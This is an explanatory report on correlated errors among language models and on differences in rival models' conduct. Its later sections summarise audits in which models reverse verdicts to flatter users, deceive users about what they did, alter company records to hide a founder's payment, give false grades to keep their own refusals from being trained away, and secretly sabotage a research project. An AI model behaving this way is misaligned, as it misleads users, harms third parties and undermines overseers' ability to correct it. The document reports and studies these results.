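Two models whose errors are unrelated will still sometimes give the same wrong answer. Suppose both miss the same 300 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. If they pick among the wrong options at random, they will agree a third of the time, or on about 100 questions. Kim and colleagues found far more agreement among 71 models that had answered 14,042 such questions on HELM, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models both erred, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, which would be 180 of the 300.

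They found a similar excess on a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions. The models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time. Random choices would have matched 12.7% of the time, because most of the questions had ten options.

Kim and colleagues also estimated which pairs of models err most alike. On HELM, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more, with the estimate rising to about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a customer who moves from one leading model to another will find that more of the remaining mistakes are the same. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures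 may not hold for their successors.

Shared errors can be especially harmful to people who don't choose the model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have been rejected by all 20. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% were rejected by all 20. Some of these people were presumably unsuited to the job, so the figure overstates the harm from shared mistakes. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject gains little when employers switch providers.

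Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions that Metaculus had already resolved. He measured error as the model's probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the average correlation barely changed when he removed the questions where this seemed likely.

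Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", but his measure exaggerates how alike they are because it compares both models in each pair with the same outcome. Two people who never spoke but gave every event a 30% chance would both be 30 points too high whenever an event didn't happen and 70 points too low whenever one did, so their errors would correlate perfectly. Part of the models' correlation must likewise come from events that were hard to foresee. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

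Other results in the study are better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model, which means many of the models' errors were avoidable.

### Hard questions or similar models

Two models can miss many of the same questions on a test simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which each model gets right 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each gets right 30% of the time. Both models score 60% overall. From that score alone, an analyst would expect both to miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the questions. On average, they will both miss 0.5 easy questions and 24.5 hard ones, or 25% of the test, even though neither model's errors depend on the other's.

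Kim and colleagues found that when two models both err on HELM, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far above the one third expected from random guessing. But unconnected models could match about as often if one wrong answer is especially tempting. If one wrong option attracts three quarters of all errors and the other two attract an eighth each, two unconnected models that both err will match 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 59%, of the time.

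Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined how much of the measured agreement question difficulty can explain. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the one by Kim and colleagues.) They borrowed a formula that psychologists use to analyze exams:

chance of a correct response = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is a model's ability, and a higher *d* means an easier item. The value *a* determines how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item. A model gets the item right by choosing the option if it is correct, or by not choosing it if it is wrong, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. They then checked whether two models succeeded and failed together more often than the formula predicted.

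The first experiment fitted the formula to the HELM and Hugging Face data twice. When every item was given the same difficulty, the models seemed strongly correlated, as in earlier work. When difficulty could vary from item to item, most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This suggests that much of the apparent monoculture arises because the same questions are easy or hard for different models.

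The second experiment casts doubt on that reading. Jo and colleagues kept the formula that allows difficulty to vary but changed which models they analyzed. They first analyzed only OpenAI's models on HELM, which probably have similar designs and training, and found almost no excess agreement. As they added other companies' models, the estimated agreement among the OpenAI models rose.

The analysis can infer a question's difficulty only from how the models in the sample perform, so it can miss how similar the models are if the sample contains only similar ones. If ten OpenAI models all miss a question about Welsh history, and the sample contains no other models, the question looks hard. If the analyst adds ten models from other companies that answer it correctly, the same failures look like a blind spot shared by OpenAI's models.

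The researchers found the same effect in simple programs they trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of the programs used the same method, random forests, and seemed unrelated when analyzed alone. Their similarity became apparent once the analysis also included programs built with other methods and simulated programs whose successes were independent by design.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so an analyst has to decide, on grounds other than the data, what counts as ordinary agreement. They reach no conclusion about HELM, because its models may be independent or may be too similar to determine this from the data. They conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, where the models fell into two groups. These groups corresponded more closely to who had built the models and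 how than to the subjects the models were good at.

If every model on the market gets a question wrong, switching providers won't help a customer, whether the models share a blind spot or the question is just hard. The reason matters more to a regulator or a large buyer who wants providers to differ, because more varied training could remove a shared blind spot but would not make a hard question easy.

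In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each and compared the answers using a file-compression program. Such programs shorten text by exploiting its patterns, so two models' answers share patterns if compressing them together saves extra space. To isolate patterns in the order of the text, Tieman and Markou removed the part of the result they could predict from scrambled copies of the answers.

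Pairs of models with less similar patterns shared fewer failures on ten unrelated benchmarks. The association was modest (−0.216 on a scale from −1 to 1), but it was negative on every benchmark and held after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. Excess shared failure, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, fell by about half, from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar.

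Tieman and Markou's chance baseline adjusts for tempting wrong answers by checking which ones other models choose. But it appears to predict how often both models will be wrong from each model's overall error rate, so hard questions could explain some of the excess over that baseline. A buyer could use the method to choose a backup model without knowing how either company trains its models, but they have not tested whether choosing this way improves results.

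### How far apart rivals are in their conduct

Audits that put several companies' models through the same scenarios have found very large differences between models for some faults and small ones for others. Every provider wants its model to stop giving wrong answers, but a model's conduct also depends on what its provider chooses to reward and forbid, which can differ between providers.

How much a customer can reduce sycophancy by switching models depends on which model they use now. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, using 600 topics with two defensible sides. They tested each model only on topics where it gave the same verdict in at least 80% of 30 attempts. Then they opened a new conversation, stated a preference for the opposite side and asked again. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its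 verdict in 5% of replies, and the small open model Mistral-7B did so in 56%.

OpenAI's GPT models reversed 12% of the time on average and Google's Gemini models 11%, so switching between those two families would hardly help. The families of open models averaged 30% to 40%, so switching from one of them to GPT or Gemini would cut the rate by roughly two thirds. The particular model can matter more than the company. Two of Google's open Gemma models, for example, had rates of 8% and 52%. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) likewise found that small models were highly sycophantic on medical questions and larger ones were much more resistant.

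Jiang and colleagues treat every reversal as sycophancy, which is too strict for some topics. Taking up running is a better idea for someone who enjoys it, so a stated preference can be a fair reason to change a verdict. Their study also did not include Claude or Grok. A complete reversal is an extreme fault, and rival models are more alike in milder forms of agreement. All 54 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favored the user's side.

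Models differ more in whether they lie to their users about what they have done. Anthropic built Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in simulated conversations and tasks, and other models score the transcripts. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better overall than GPT-5 in a Petri audit. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the audit found problems in all 14 models tested, while The Decoder singled out Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 for high rates of deception toward users.

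Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) repeated the exercise in January with newer models and 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best and rarely deceived users. Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models did, often by doing something nobody had requested and then misrepresenting it when questioned. A customer who caught Grok 4 doing this had clearly better models to switch to.

Anthropic sells one of the two models that came out best, which is a reason to treat its audit with some caution, though it used scoring models from Google and OpenAI alongside its own. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as neutral. The scores show only how models compare with one another, because the absolute numbers depend on which scenarios the testers wrote.

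Models differ most in whether they help with wrongdoing. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran simulations with models from six companies. In one, the founder of a failing startup asks an agent to help him close the company and hide a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 of its runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Google's three models ranged from 0 to 13, so a customer could have avoided most of the problem by switching to another Google model.

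Claude models did much worse in another of these tests. Lynch and colleagues had models grade transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction, and told them that an honest grade would help train such refusals away. Five Claude models gave a false grade in 62% to 86% of attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in 11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that repeatedly and secretly sabotaged a research project, in 11 of 20 runs.

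| Conduct tested | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing a verdict to suit the user (Jiang and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash, 5% | Mistral-7B, 56% |
| Altering records to hide a payment (Lynch and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0% | DeepSeek V4, 100% |
| Giving a false grade to protect refusals (Lynch and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1% | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% |
| Secretly sabotaging a project (Lynch and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, 0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 55% |

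Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They searched for scenarios that made models fail and tuned those scenarios on particular models, so a low rate may only mean that they missed that model's weak spot. The graded transcripts, for example, concerned surveillance and the welfare of AI systems, which Claude models often treat as moral issues. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. Still, a gap between 0 and 20 runs out of 20 is too large to be due to chance, and no company's models did best in every test.

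A provider's next model may behave worse than its last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research group FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to talk people into seriously harmful acts. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried less than 10% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused. Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had been an improvement, so anyone who chose Gemini for that reason would have lost that benefit by upgrading.

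These results suggest that switching providers can help a customer whose assistant lies about its actions or abruptly changes its verdicts. It helps little if the customer wants less everyday validation or is complaining about a factual error that the best models share. Switching also would not have given a business much protection from the agent break-ins of 2026, which involved models from four large providers. One possible explanation for these differences is that a provider can decide to train its model to refuse fraudulent requests, whereas mild agreement comes from users' preferences, which are much the same everywhere.

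When a request harms someone else, differences between rival models can make matters worse, because competition lets unscrupulous customers choose the least careful model. For example, a founder who wants to hide a payment from his investors has a reason to switch from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to DeepSeek V4, and the investors have no say in the choice.

### Replacing a model or consulting two

A customer who replaces one model with an equally accurate rival will get as many wrong answers as before, though some of them will be different. A customer who consults both models can investigate wherever the answers differ.

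Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The table shows what comparing their answers would reveal if their errors were independent, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.40, which Begin and colleagues measured between four families of small open models. When both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if their errors are independent and 60% of the time, as on HELM, if their errors are correlated.

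| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 10 | 46 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 3 | 28 |
| The models disagree | 187 | 126 |
| First model's 100 mistakes that a comparison exposes | 97 | 72 |

With correlated errors, replacing the first model with the second would remove 54 of the first model's mistakes and introduce 54 new ones. A user who consulted both and resolved every disagreement correctly would catch 72 of the first model's mistakes, but would have to check 126 questions to do so. The remaining 28 are more dangerous than before, because the models' agreement makes them look confirmed.

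Begin and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of independent forecasters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two models with a correlation of 0.40 count as about 1.43 independent ones, while two runs of the same model, with a correlation of 0.68, count as only 1.19. Asking a rival's model therefore adds more than asking the first model again, but much less than asking an independent one. Begin and colleagues used test questions about common misconceptions, which may have raised both correlations.

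A second model is a better check when it answers the question itself than when it marks the first model's answer. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same company.

A second assistant is less useful against flattery, since users tend to tell both the same one-sided story. If GPT and Gemini models reversed their verdicts independently, at the average rates Jiang and colleagues found, both would do so on only about 1% of questions. The actual overlap is probably higher, because reversals were concentrated in certain subjects, with a rate across all 17 models of 7% for environmental questions and 39% for education.

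A user can do an easier check, based on Jiang and colleagues' method, by starting a new conversation with the same assistant and leaving out their preference. Jiang and colleagues' models gave a consistent verdict when the question did not reveal what the user wanted. Like other workarounds, this check puts little pressure on the provider to change the model.
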